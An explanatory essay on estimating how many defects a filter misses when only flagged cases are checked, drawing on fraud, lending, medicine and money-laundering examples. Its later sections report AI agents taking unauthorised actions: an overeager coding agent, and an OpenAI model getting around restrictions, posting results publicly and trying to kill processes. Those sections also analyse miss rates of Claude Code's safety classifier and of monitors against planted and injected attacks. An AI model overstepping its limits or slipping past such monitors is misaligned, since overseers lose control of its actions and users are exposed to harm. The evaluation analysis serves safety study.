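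Differences between decision-makers can reveal some of the missing outcomes. If a court assigns defendants to judges at random, a lenient judge will release some defendants whom a strict judge would have detained, so their outcomes can be observed. Lakkaraju and colleagues used this to compare algorithms with judges. Chen and colleagues worked out when the method gives an exact answer, concluded that the necessary assumptions are too strong for many settings, and derived bounds for settings where they don't hold. A company could similarly send outputs at random to one of two filters with different thresholds. It would learn about the outputs between the two thresholds, but not about those below the lower one.

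### Recorded reasons, unrecorded reasons and overlap

Statisticians can sometimes correct for selection without new checks, but only if two conditions hold. Selection must have depended only on recorded features and chance, and every kind of case must have had some chance of selection, a condition called overlap. Liu and colleagues show that the data give a single answer instead of a range when both conditions hold and the chances of selection don't get arbitrarily close to zero.

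Suppose a company reviews a random half of its Spanish outputs and a random tenth of its English ones. Each reviewed Spanish output then stands for two and each reviewed English output for ten, and the weighted total is a fair estimate for all the outputs. This works despite the uneven selection because the company knows exactly what share of each language it reviewed, and both languages are in the sample.

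The correction fails when people select cases for reasons that the records don't contain. In the screening example, the scaling assumed that the 40 people with normal scans who had a biopsy were typical of all 400. If doctors chose them because of a lump or a family history, cancer is probably rarer among the other 360, which would make the corrected sensitivity of 57% too low. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, the disease rates among people who test positive and among people who test negative are unbiased if referral depended only on the test result, but not if other information about the patient influenced it. An analyst can't tell from the data which happened, since Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023) conclude from their review of methods, *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, that the data don't reveal why values are missing.

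Unrecorded reasons can do more than make the results less precise. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to read electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from emergency patients. The models learned from patients whom doctors had sent for catheterisation, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries, and predicted who would later have a stent or a bypass. Given one catheterised patient who had either procedure and one who had neither, the models gave the first a higher score 74% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

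The researchers then ran the models on patients whom doctors hadn't tested, and compared the scores with major cardiac events over the next 30 days. When one of these patients had an event and another didn't, the models ranked the one with the event higher only 38% to 48% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

Some heart disease doesn't show on an ECG. Doctors usually catheterise a patient with a normal-looking ECG only if something else worries them, such as the symptoms or a blood test. Tested patients with normal-looking ECGs are therefore often ill, and a model given only the ECG learns to treat a normal one as a warning sign, which it isn't among untested patients. In a simulation, weighting the cases by their true chance of being tested, which depended partly on information hidden from the model, prevented this reversal, but weighting them by their ECGs alone didn't.

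The two groups had different outcomes, a procedure in one and a cardiac event in the other, but that can't be the whole explanation. For the same untested patients and the same cardiac events, models trained to detect types of heart attack that are easier to see on an ECG put the right patient first 68% to 71% of the time.

An automated filter has the opposite problem from a doctor. If the company logs the filter's inputs, it has a record of everything that influenced selection, so the first condition is fully met. But with a hard threshold, only outputs above the line are reviewed, and all of them are, so there is no overlap. Weighting can't fix this, because each flagged output had a 100% chance of review and so represents only itself, leaving the 980,000 others unrepresented. A model trained on the reviewed outputs will still produce predictions for the others, but these are extrapolations.

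De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that overlap is rare even when people do the selecting, since some cases look so clear that everyone decides them the same way. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail, so courts may have no record of how they behave on release. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose trusting the experts. When experts almost always pass over a certain kind of case, the analyst records those cases as negative and applies the usual corrections to the rest.

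They tried this on the first referral for each child in records from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate. It made little difference with the real data. With partly artificial data, it greatly improved the model's results on calls that staff confidently screened out, but the researchers had constructed those data so that staff were always right about such calls. The equivalent assumption for an automated filter is that outputs with very low scores are sound. That may be true, but a company measuring recall is trying to find out whether it is.

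### When flagged cases are enough

If a filter flags outputs at random, the queue is a representative sample of all outputs. Precision, prevalence and the unflagged defect rate are all about equal, and recall is about 2%. In the running example, the unflagged outputs would contain roughly 245,000 defects. Projecting the queue's 25% to all 1,000,000 outputs is right only in this case, when the filter is useless. The company would have to know from the filter's design that it flags at random, because a selective filter could also produce a queue that is 25% defective.

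A filter that selects for one kind of defect can still be random with respect to another. Suppose a filter flags abusive language, and reviewers notice that some of the flagged outputs also contain wrong dates. If wrong dates are unrelated to abuse, their rate among flagged outputs is a fair estimate of their rate among all outputs. But the two could easily be related, for instance if long conversations produce more of both.

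The opposite extreme is a filter that flags every defect. If the company knows its filter does this, it knows that the unflagged defect rate is zero. An audit's search for repeated payments comes close, because its rule nearly matches the definition of a repeat. Here, too, the knowledge comes from outside the queue, from comparing the rule with the definition.

Some defects come to light whether or not the filter flags them. Cardholders dispute payments they didn't make, and patients with an undetected illness get worse. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, cite an outside check of the Epic Sepsis Model, which many hospitals use to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Its recall was 33%, less than twice that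 of picking 18% of patients at random. Calculating this required identifying sepsis in patients without an alert, which could not be done from the alerts alone.

Waiting for defects to surface is usually a weaker test than looking for them. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) describes a study of lung scans in which only 57 of 131 patients with normal or near-normal results had the definitive test for a blood clot. The researchers judged the other 74 by how they fared afterwards, so a patient whose small clot dissolved unnoticed would have counted as healthy.

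If only some of the missed defects come to light, they give only an upper bound on the filter's recall. Suppose the filter caught 5,000 defects, and customers complain about 300 unflagged outputs that all prove defective. The filter missed at least those 300, so its recall is at most 5,000 out of 5,300, or about 94%. More such complaints would lower the upper bound but would not give a lower bound, because the outputs nobody complained about could contain no further defects or many thousands.

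## Fraud-alert queues and filters that learn from their own alerts

Card fraud differs from the running example in two ways. Cardholders complain about payments they didn't make, so a bank eventually hears about some of the frauds that its filter passed. The bank also uses its investigators' verdicts to retrain the filter, so gaps in those verdicts affect which payments the next version flags.

### A hundred checks a day

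In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues modelled a fraud queue on their industrial partner's. The filter ranks each day's payments by estimated probability of fraud, and investigators check the cards behind the riskiest payments, up to a limit the researchers set at 100 a day. In *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018) used the same limit with about 200,000 payments a day, so investigators checked roughly one payment in 2,000. The payments company Stripe reports that larger companies review a smaller fraction of their transactions.

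When the queue has a fixed length, precision depends on how much fraud there is as well as on the filter. If investigators check 100 cards on a day when criminals use 50 stolen ones, precision can't exceed 50%, however good the filter is. If criminals use 400, recall can't exceed 25%. In one dataset that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied, precision peaked in February 2015, the month with the most fraudulent cards, and was low in October 2014, the month with the fewest. A rise in precision may therefore reflect more fraud rather than a better filter.

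The researchers therefore proposed a second measure, which divides the number of fraudulent cards caught by the most that investigators could have caught that day. Suppose investigators check 100 cards and find 40 of the day's 50 fraudulent ones. Precision is 40%, but the second measure is 80%, which here equals recall. The bank can calculate the second measure only after a delay, because it needs the total number of fraudulent cards. Even then, the total includes only frauds that someone noticed. If another ten fraudulent cards went unnoticed, recall was actually 40 out of 60, or 67%.

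The labels come from investigators, whose verdicts usually arrive within a day, and from cardholders, whose reports may take weeks. Cardholders dispute a payment when they find a strange one on a statement, and this can lead to a chargeback, in which the bank takes the money back from the merchant. If nobody has confirmed or reported a payment as fraud after a set period, the bank labels it genuine and adds it to the training data.

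### Training on verdicts

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues call this arrangement "alert-feedback interaction". The filter determines which payments investigators label, and those labels help train the next filter. The labeled payments are very unrepresentative of payments overall. In 15 days of data from Carcillo and colleagues, 0.13% of all cards were fraudulent, compared with 23% of cards that scored above 0.95 and 62% of those that scored above 0.99.

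Dal Pozzolo and colleagues compared two ways to train a filter under these conditions, using more than 75 million online payments by European cardholders, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. They replayed the payments day by day. Each day, the filter selected 100 cards and received their labels immediately, while the labels for all other payments arrived a week later in the main experiments. One design trained a single model on both the immediate and delayed labels. The other trained a separate model on each set of labels, then averaged the two models' scores.

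The averaged models gave more precise alerts than the pooled model in both of the study's datasets, probably because the verdicts are few and have little influence when pooled with many more delayed labels. Even a model trained only on the verdicts gave more precise alerts than the pooled one. But it was by far the worst at ranking all the payments, as opposed to the riskiest hundred. It had learned to separate frauds from payments that look like frauds, and had seen few ordinary payments.

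The researchers also tried a standard correction for selection bias, which gives more weight to training cases that resemble the under-represented ones. It made the model trained on verdicts worse, but it worked for a model trained on randomly chosen payments of more than €500. They attribute this to the filter selecting payments because they look fraudulent, which means the correction gives the least weight to the cases most likely to be frauds.

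This is good evidence about how to get precise alerts, but weak evidence about missed fraud. The researchers describe the delayed labels as free from selection bias, which is true in that every payment eventually gets one. But a payment is labelled "genuine" unless someone has confirmed or reported it as fraud. A fraud that everyone overlooked therefore counts as genuine in the test data too, and a filter that correctly flagged it would appear to have raised a false alarm.

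One remedy is to have investigators also check some payments that the filter didn't flag. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because investigators would ignore requests to check payments that are probably genuine, and each such check would take time away from a riskier payment. Practice evidently varies, since Shuster and colleagues describe random checks as routine.

Carcillo and colleagues tested the idea on 12 million payments over 60 days. Replacing five of the 100 daily checks with randomly chosen payments made the alerts significantly less precise. This is unsurprising, because if 0.2% of payments are fraudulent, five random checks a day for 60 days have less than an even chance of finding any fraud. Labelling 1,000 random unreviewed payments a day as genuine, without checking them, raised precision by about 6%. This is also unsurprising, because at the same fraud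 rate only about two of those 1,000 labels are wrong.

Marfaing and Garcia (2018), in *Computer-Assisted Fraud Detection, From Active Learning to Reward Maximization*, argue that a fraud queue should simply find as many frauds per check as possible, because European data-protection law requires a person to verify a fraud before the company acts against the user. On three public datasets, methods that picked cases for their value as training data found fewer frauds than methods that picked the most suspicious cases. Even when the researchers used the training-value methods for only the first 100 checks, those methods didn't catch up later.

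This is a convincing case against random checks if the aim is to find frauds quickly. However, every model in that test began with a correctly labelled random sample of 1% of the cases, which a filter trained on its own alerts doesn't have. None of these researchers were trying to measure how many frauds a live filter misses, which is the main reason to check payments at random.

### How a new fraud stays hidden

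Recording unchecked payments as genuine is nearly always right, but the few errors are concentrated in the kinds of fraud the filter misses. Training the filter on these records can make it even more likely to miss those kinds of fraud.

A bank's investigators check 3,000 payments a month. The filter scores each payment by the share of similar payments in its training data that are labelled as fraud. A payment must score at least 2% to enter the queue. Fraudsters start using stolen cards for small charges on subscription websites. The bank's training data contain 10,000 older payments of this kind, 20 of them labelled as fraud, so new ones score 0.2%.

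In the first month, 10,000 more such payments arrive, and 500 of them are fraudulent. None scores high enough for review. If no cardholder complains, the bank records all 10,000 as genuine. The filter is then retrained on data with 20 recorded frauds in 20,000 payments, so the score falls to 0.1%. The fraudsters see that their charges go through and make more of them.

Meanwhile, the bank faces 1,500 frauds a month of a familiar kind. Investigators' verdicts keep improving the filter's ability to recognise these.

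| Month | New frauds | Score of the new kind | Familiar frauds caught | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 500 | 0.20% | 900 | 30% | 45% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.10% | 1,050 | 35% | 42% |
| 3 | 1,500 | 0.07% | 1,200 | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 2,000 | 0.05% | 1,350 | 45% | 39% |

A manager would see precision and the number of frauds caught both rise by half. But the number missed has almost doubled, from 1,100 to 2,150 a month. By the fourth month, one in five of these subscription payments is fraudulent, but the filter's estimate is one in 2,000. Correct labels for the first month alone would have raised the score to 520 in 20,000, or 2.6%, enough to put these payments in the queue.

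The example is a worst case because nobody complains and the new frauds share no features with the old ones that the filter could use to detect them. The falling score also depends on the bank recording unchecked payments as genuine. If the bank left them out of the training data, the score would stay at 0.2%, though the filter would still miss the new fraud.

Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, give a formal model of this kind of labelling for hospital patients, whose records may count them as healthy if nobody tested them. The recorded label equals the true label if someone checked the case, and "negative" otherwise. If checks don't favour the defective cases within a given kind, then for that kind

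recorded defect rate = true defect rate × share checked

A model trained on the records learns the recorded rate. In the example, the share checked is zero, so the recorded rate for each new month is zero whatever the true rate. The filter's scores then determine the next month's checks, which creates the loop. Chang and Wiens warn of a similar effect in medicine, where a model trained on such records may recommend fewer tests for women if doctors already test them too little.

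They propose a correction that accounts for each patient's estimated chance of being tested, and it reduced the bias in their simulations. Like the corrections in the previous section, it needs overlap, so it wouldn't help with payments below a hard threshold.

### What chargebacks add

Chargebacks can break the feedback loop because cardholders check their statements without knowing the fraud score. If they dispute 40% of the subscription frauds, the score rises to 1.1% after the first month's labels and 2.1% after the second month's, so investigators start to see these payments. If they dispute only 10%, the score is still about 1% after four months of labels, and the new fraud stays out of the queue.

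Disputes also take time to arrive. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk about fraud detection at Stripe, Manapat describes waiting 60 days for them before using payments to train or test a model. With that delay, the new fraud wouldn't enter the queue until about the fifth month, even at the 40% dispute rate.

Chargebacks leave out frauds that nobody notices or that the cardholder doesn't bother to report. They also include some payments that the cardholder made but has forgotten or regrets. A large purchase in a foreign city is easy to spot on a statement, and the filter probably flags it too. A small monthly charge from a company with a plausible name may get past both the cardholder and the filter. The frauds found through disputes may therefore differ from the others that the filter missed, and counting them gives only an upper bound on recall, as with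 customer complaints in the previous section.

### When the filter blocks the payment

Many companies automatically block any payment that scores above a threshold instead of sending suspicious payments to investigators. Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021), who work at the travel company Booking.com, point out in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* that blocking hides the labels that would otherwise arrive from outside, because nobody disputes a payment that didn't go through.

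A company that blocks suspicious payments learns about some of the frauds it missed when customers dispute the charges. It doesn't learn how many of the payments it blocked were genuine, because some genuine customers complain when their card fails but others buy elsewhere. The company therefore can't calculate even the filter's precision. This gap is the reverse of the one in review by exception.

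A filter that rarely blocks genuine payments can still have modest precision, meaning that many of the payments it blocks are genuine. Stripe's *How we built it* puts fraud at roughly one payment in 1,000 and reports that its filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. Based on these rounded figures, a million payments would include roughly 1,000 frauds and 1,000 wrongly blocked payments. Even if the filter stopped every fraud, only about half of the payments it blocked would be fraudulent.

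Blocking payments also weakens the next filter. Manapat describes a model that was retrained after a year of blocking, using the same features and method, and did much worse than the original. The first model had stopped the payments it recognised as fraud, so the second model's training data didn't include their outcomes. Fraudsters also change their behaviour, he says, but that didn't explain so large a drop.

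His remedy is to let a small random share of the high-scoring payments through and count how many prove fraudulent. In his example, a company handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 100,000 score above the blocking threshold. It releases 5% of these, or 5,000, and 4,000 prove fraudulent. Precision is therefore about 80%, and the full 100,000 contain an estimated 80,000 frauds. Disputes reveal another 10,000 frauds among the 900,000 payments below the threshold, so recall is 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%.

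Random release supplies the missing data above the threshold, but the 10,000 frauds counted below it are still only those that cardholders disputed. If cardholders overlook the same share of frauds on both sides of the threshold, the errors cancel and the recall estimate of 89% is right. But if they report every high-scoring fraud and only half of the low-scoring ones, there are 20,000 frauds below the threshold and recall is 80%.

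Releasing 4,000 frauds is expensive, and most of the payments with the highest scores are almost certainly fraudulent. Manapat therefore recommends releasing more payments near the threshold, where the filter is least certain, and very few with the highest scores, perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. The company records each payment's chance of release, and the analysis gives more weight to payments that had a smaller chance. Releasing fewer high-scoring payments saves money but can make the estimates unstable, because a released payment that had a one-in-10,000 chance counts as 10,000 payments. Stripe's estimates jumped when such payments entered or left its 90-day window.

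The releases also have to be independent of one another. A fraudster whose card fails often retries it several times, so Manapat suggests releasing or blocking the whole checkout session. The company can then use this data to test any number of new models and thresholds, including ones it has never used. Tax and colleagues similarly suggest using a control group, or another source of unbiased data, to set a threshold when blocking has hidden the outcomes.

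### Rejected loan applicants

Lenders, such as the small-loans company that D'Amour advised, have the same problem with applicants they turn down. Their usual remedy, called "reject inference", is to estimate how rejected applicants would have repaid, so that the next credit-scoring model can take them into account.

The simplest method predicts the missing outcomes with a model built on accepted applicants, then trains on those predictions as if they were real. This makes the dataset larger but adds no information about the rejected group. Another method assumes that rejected applicants would default more often than accepted ones with the same score, perhaps twice as often. That may be more realistic, but the result depends on the multiplier the analyst chose. Lenders can also look up how rejected applicants repaid loans from other companies. This provides real evidence, but only about people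 whom another lender accepted.

A lender could instead approve a random sample of the applicants it would normally reject. If it approves 200 out of 4,000 such applicants in a year and 40 default, it can estimate that about 800 of the 4,000 would have defaulted. This requires no assumption about the rejected group, but with loans of $5,000 each the defaults could cost up to $200,000, and reject inference is popular largely because it avoids that cost.

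### Testing just below the line

Banks also monitor accounts for money laundering, where they can't rely on anything like chargebacks because the customer is usually a willing participant and has no reason to complain. The software flags customers who cross set thresholds, such as a limit on total cash deposits in a month, and investigators decide which of them to report to the authorities as suspicious.

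Banks set these thresholds using above-the-line and below-the-line testing. Open Exam Prep's *Rules-Based Transaction Monitoring*, a study guide, describes this as sampling cases just above and just below a threshold, and calls it the standard tuning technique. If cases just above the threshold are rarely suspicious, the bank can consider raising it. If cases just below the threshold, which the alert queue leaves out, are often suspicious, the bank should consider lowering it.

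Suppose a rule flags customers who deposit more than $50,000 in cash in a month. Another 2,000 customers deposit between $40,000 and $50,000. Investigators examine a random 200 of these and judge ten, or 5%, to be suspicious. Lowering the threshold to $40,000 would then add 2,000 alerts and find about 100 suspicious customers. If 6% of customers just above $50,000 are suspicious, there is little reason to keep the threshold there, because customers in the next band down are almost as likely to be suspicious. If the figure is 30%, the current threshold is easier to defend.

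Supervisors encourage above- and below-the-line testing, though the published guidance leaves banks considerable freedom. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the territory's banks, reviewed how they design their monitoring software. Its *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024) lists these tests among the methods that banks commonly use, and states that there is no standard method for setting thresholds. Most of the banks had policies on how and when to review their systems, with reviews every 12 to 24 months, and some held extra reviews after events such as a surge in alerts. *Thematic Review of AI’s Transaction Monitoring Systems* (Lam, 2023), a set of HKMA training slides, includes the tests among good practices, but the slides aren't part of the formal requirements.

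A New York rule, in the text published by Justia, requires banks to test a monitoring program before and after putting it into use, and to keep written records of its thresholds and the assumptions behind them. The testing includes data mapping, the logic of the program's rules and the program's output. CBUAE, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, asks for similar tests and records. A bank could do all of this carefully and still have no estimate of how many suspicious customers it misses.

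The performance measures HKMA found in use have a similar gap. Banks tracked the number of alerts, the share that were false alarms and the share that led to a report, all of which describe only flagged cases. One bank used a machine-learning model to close low-risk alerts automatically, and had people check a sample of the closed ones. Checking the sample is a good test of that model, but it can't reveal suspicious customers who never triggered an alert.

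Below-the-line testing samples unflagged customers, but only those just below the line. In the example, suppose another 498,000 customers deposit less than $40,000. Besides the 100 suspicious customers just below the line, the rule would miss about 500 in this group if one in 1,000 is suspicious, or about 50 if one in 10,000 is. The sample of 200 would look the same in both cases. The bank also can't apply the sample's 5% rate to everyone below the line, which would give 25,000 suspicious customers, because the sample comes from the part of the unflagged group where suspicious customers should be most common.

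The method also tests one rule at a time. A customer who launders money through many small transfers may be far below the limit on cash deposits, and if the bank has no rule for that pattern, it has no line to test below. Some of the banks that HKMA reviewed regularly checked whether their rules covered the risks of their products and known laundering methods. Such checks can reveal a missing rule, but only for a laundering method someone has already thought of. To estimate how many suspicious customers it misses in total, the bank would have to give the other 498,000 some chance of review.

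## Miss rates measured on reported, planted or flagged cases

Organisations often estimate how many defects a filter misses using methods that are easier than checking unflagged cases. They test the filter on defects that people happened to notice or on defects they planted, compare defect rates within the flagged queue, or measure how much the defects caught by two detectors overlap. Each method produces a figure that resembles a miss rate, but the defects used to calculate it may differ from those in ordinary traffic.

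Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier blocks risky actions, is a useful test of these methods because Anthropic has published results from several of them. Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the code editor VS Code, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The classifier doesn't check file reads, which change nothing, or edits inside the project, which the user can inspect later. Among the actions it does check, a flagged case is one it blocks, and the miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it allows.

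### Actions that somebody noticed

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that the classifier had missed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to do something dangerous that the user hadn't authorised. An agent asked to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a project's code) might, for example, start deleting branches on the shared server when the user may have meant only the local copies.

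A 17% miss rate on 52 cases is about nine misses. With so few cases, the classifier's true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30% (the 95% confidence interval).

The classifier's fast first stage alone missed 6.6% of the 52 actions, so more than half of these misses were actions that the first stage had stopped and the slower second stage released. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

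The 17% miss rate, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", was measured on 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or a later check had flagged it. The rate is higher than the 5.7% that the classifier missed on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, but the 52 don't include any dangerous action that an employee approved and nobody questioned afterwards. Such actions are missing from both the denominator and the count of misses, so collecting more cases in the same way would narrow the interval without including them.

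Suppose employees notice one dangerous action in five, so the 52 come from a total of 260. If the classifier misses 40% of the 208 that nobody noticed, its overall miss rate is 35%. If it misses only 5% of them, the overall rate is 7%. Both figures are outside the interval, which allows for chance but not for how people found the cases.

Denials also come only from sessions where the agent asks for permission. Anthropic reported in August that, among Claude Code users generally, 25% of interactive sessions start with the permission prompts switched off. Nobody can deny an action in those sessions, so any harm has to be discovered another way. OpenAI's comparison of its monitor with employees' reports has the same gap.

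### Planted cases

An organisation that plants defects knows how many there are, so it can calculate the share that reviewers miss. In the study of paid testers, the testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 937. Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. It follows that 137 commands were stopped by both and 110 by neither.

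| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

This study has counts for every combination of outcomes, including the 110 dangerous commands that both the testers and the classifier missed. The classifier's miss rate on this set is 116 out of 1,053, or 11%. Because the testers and the classifier judged the same commands, the study is strong evidence that the classifier stops blatant dangers better than inattentive people do.

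The table also provides a check on the method of testing on reported cases. The classifier missed 4% of the commands that testers refused and 12% of those they approved. If the researchers had known only about the refused commands, they would have put the miss rate at 4% instead of 11%. If employees' denials are similarly skewed toward actions the classifier catches, the true miss rate on overeager actions is higher than 17%. A true rate above 17% seems more likely than one below it, although the two sets of actions are quite different.

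The 11% can't be used as the miss rate in ordinary use either. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas the overeager actions were hard to judge because the user had asked for something similar. Anthropic's account also omits the number of different commands. If the researchers reused a few dozen, the result depends heavily on which ones they chose, and the 1,053 trials are less informative than they appear.

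In another test, the AI safety company Apollo Research spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some successful attacks with Anthropic and kept others back. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo retested it on the attacks it had withheld. Across both the shared and withheld attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that the 7% "should not be taken as the miss rate on real traffic", because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses and made them more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted.

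| Test cases | Number | Missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real overeager actions (March 2026) | 52 | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data (March 2026) | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands shown to testers (August 2026) | 1,053 | 11% |
| Apollo's synthetic attacks, before strengthening | not given | 12% |
| Apollo's synthetic attacks, after strengthening | not given | 7% |

The test cases differ and the classifier changed between March and August, so these five figures don't form a trend. In March alone, the miss rate was three times as high on the real actions as on the artificial ones. Neither the individual figures nor their average gives the classifier's general miss rate.

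One detector's recall can vary widely with the material it checks. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested an AI auditor, a model that checks other models' work, on programs whose defects were known from tests the auditor couldn't see. Over eight readings, it flagged 30% of the defective general-purpose programs and 88% of the defective scientific ones. When Dong reworded the scientific task to focus on a single step instead of the whole problem, the auditor flagged only 73% of the same defective programs.

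The auditor also flagged 16% of the correct general-purpose programs. It flagged 69% of the correct scientific programs before the rewording and 36% after it. Some of its higher recall on scientific code therefore came from flagging more programs, whether or not they were correct. A recall figure from a planted test means little without the share of sound cases that the detector flagged under the same conditions.

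*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) describes a method that Mills proposed in 1972. A team plants artificial defects in a program, sees what share of them the testers find, and assumes that the testers found the same share of the real ones. If they find 80 of 100 planted defects and 40 real ones, the method estimates that there are 50 real defects, so ten remain. Critics replied that planted defects are much easier to find than real ones. If the testers found only half of the real defects, 40 remain instead of ten.

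Testing a filter on deliberately adversarial cases could make it look worse than it is, because an attack designed to slip past a classifier may be harder to catch than an agent's ordinary mistake. The test could also make the filter look better than it is, if real mistakes look more innocent than attacks. There is no way to tell which error is larger without some unflagged real cases for comparison.

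Planted cases work much better for measuring change. On the attacks Apollo had kept back, the strengthened classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those it had caught. Anthropic couldn't have tuned the classifier to these attacks, so this is good evidence of a real improvement, even though the miss rates before and after apply only to Apollo's attacks. Planting is also the only one of these methods that can test a filter on a kind of harm that hasn't happened yet.

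A planted case tests a filter only if it reaches the filter. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether hostile text in the material an agent reads could take control of the agent. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But with auto mode switched off, Anthropic's latest models still resisted all but 0.09% of the attempts on average. Since almost every attack failed without the classifier, the result is reassuring about the whole product but provides almost no information about the classifier's miss rate. The test was also narrower than 720 different attacks would have been, because it repeated 72 scenarios ten times each.

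### Replaying known failures

OpenAI has combined reported and planted cases by recreating situations in which one of its models had already misbehaved. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model did things that existing tests hadn't anticipated, such as getting around restrictions and posting its results on a public website. OpenAI paused access and added safeguards, including a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it.

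OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity. Real incidents make more realistic test cases than invented attacks. To identify the misses, someone must also have examined what the model did when the monitor raised no alarm.

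But a replay can include only failures that the company already knows about. OpenAI had also used these incidents to design the safeguards, so the replay is closer to Apollo's retest on the attacks it had shared than to its retest on the ones it had withheld. OpenAI doesn't report the number of replays or a miss rate. It notes that the model may not repeat the same misaligned action, because its behaviour is random and the reconstruction is imperfect. A replay may therefore raise no alarm because the model behaved well, and such a replay shouldn't count as either a success or a miss for the monitor.

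The severity ratings may also depend on luck. In one of the low-severity misses, the model tried to stop every process it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out before it ran. The miss is minor if actions are rated by their outcome, but it might not be to someone who wants to know what the monitor lets through.

OpenAI restored limited access after the test and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the following weeks. This result again reflects only what people and monitors noticed.

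### Comparing groups inside the flagged set

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a scale of 0 to 10, where 7 is equivalent to deleting rows from a live database.

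Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of the manually approved ones and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. The gap held at every severity level. Anthropic counts this as evidence that auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions.

The comparison covers only flagged sessions, but a user choosing a mode wants to know about all sessions. To estimate that, we need to know how often the pipeline flags sessions in each mode. Suppose, using made-up rates, that it flags 1% of manually approved sessions and 2.6% of auto mode sessions.

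| Per 100,000 sessions | Manual approval | Auto mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,600 |
| Share of flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Flagged sessions with such harm | 63 | 62 |

With these flag rates, the two modes produce the same number of known harmful sessions. Auto mode has a lower share of harmful sessions among those flagged only because the pipeline flagged more of its harmless sessions. This could happen if auto mode sessions run longer and so contain more that can trigger a flag. If the flag rates are equal, auto mode has about 60% fewer harmful sessions among those flagged, and if its sessions are flagged less often, auto mode's advantage is larger.

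Publishing the flag rates would help but wouldn't be enough to show which mode has less serious harm, because unflagged sessions can contain harm too. Suppose the pipeline flags 1% of sessions in both modes, giving 63 known harmful sessions per 100,000 with manual approval and 24 in auto mode. If serious harm also occurs in one in 2,000 unflagged manual sessions and one in 1,000 unflagged auto mode sessions, the totals are about 113 and 123, so manual approval has slightly fewer harmful sessions. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to grade a random sample of unflagged sessions from each mode on the same scales.

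Even complete counts would leave some doubt about whether the mode caused the difference. Users choose their mode, and people who approve actions by hand may be doing riskier work. Sessions may also contain different amounts of work, so harm per task could be a fairer measure than harm per session. The most convincing test would assign the mode at random and sample sessions from both groups, whether or not they were flagged.

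Researchers who study policing have the same problem with records of police stops. In *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo imagine officers who see white and black civilians behaving identically. The officers stop white civilians only for serious violent crimes but stop black civilians whatever they are doing. If the officers then use force equally often against the white and black civilians they stop, the records show no bias, even though many of the black civilians had done nothing to justify a stop.

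In an invented example, officers see 1,000 people from each group, stop 10 white and 200 black civilians, and use force in a fifth of each group's stops. The rate per stop is the same for both groups, but officers have used force against two white and 40 black civilians. Knox and colleagues add that recording more details about each stop rarely corrects the problem. They calculate bounds from the existing records, but expect the best estimates to come from data on all encounters, including those that didn't lead to a stop.

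### Estimating misses from the overlap of two detectors

Biologists use a method called capture–recapture to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch some animals, mark and release them, then catch a second batch and count how many are marked. If half of the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about half of the population. In principle, the same method can estimate the number of defects, with two detectors in place of the two batches.

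El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, set out the calculation for two people who separately inspect the same software. The estimates are

total defects = (caught by A × caught by B) / caught by both

missed by both = (caught only by A × caught only by B) / caught by both

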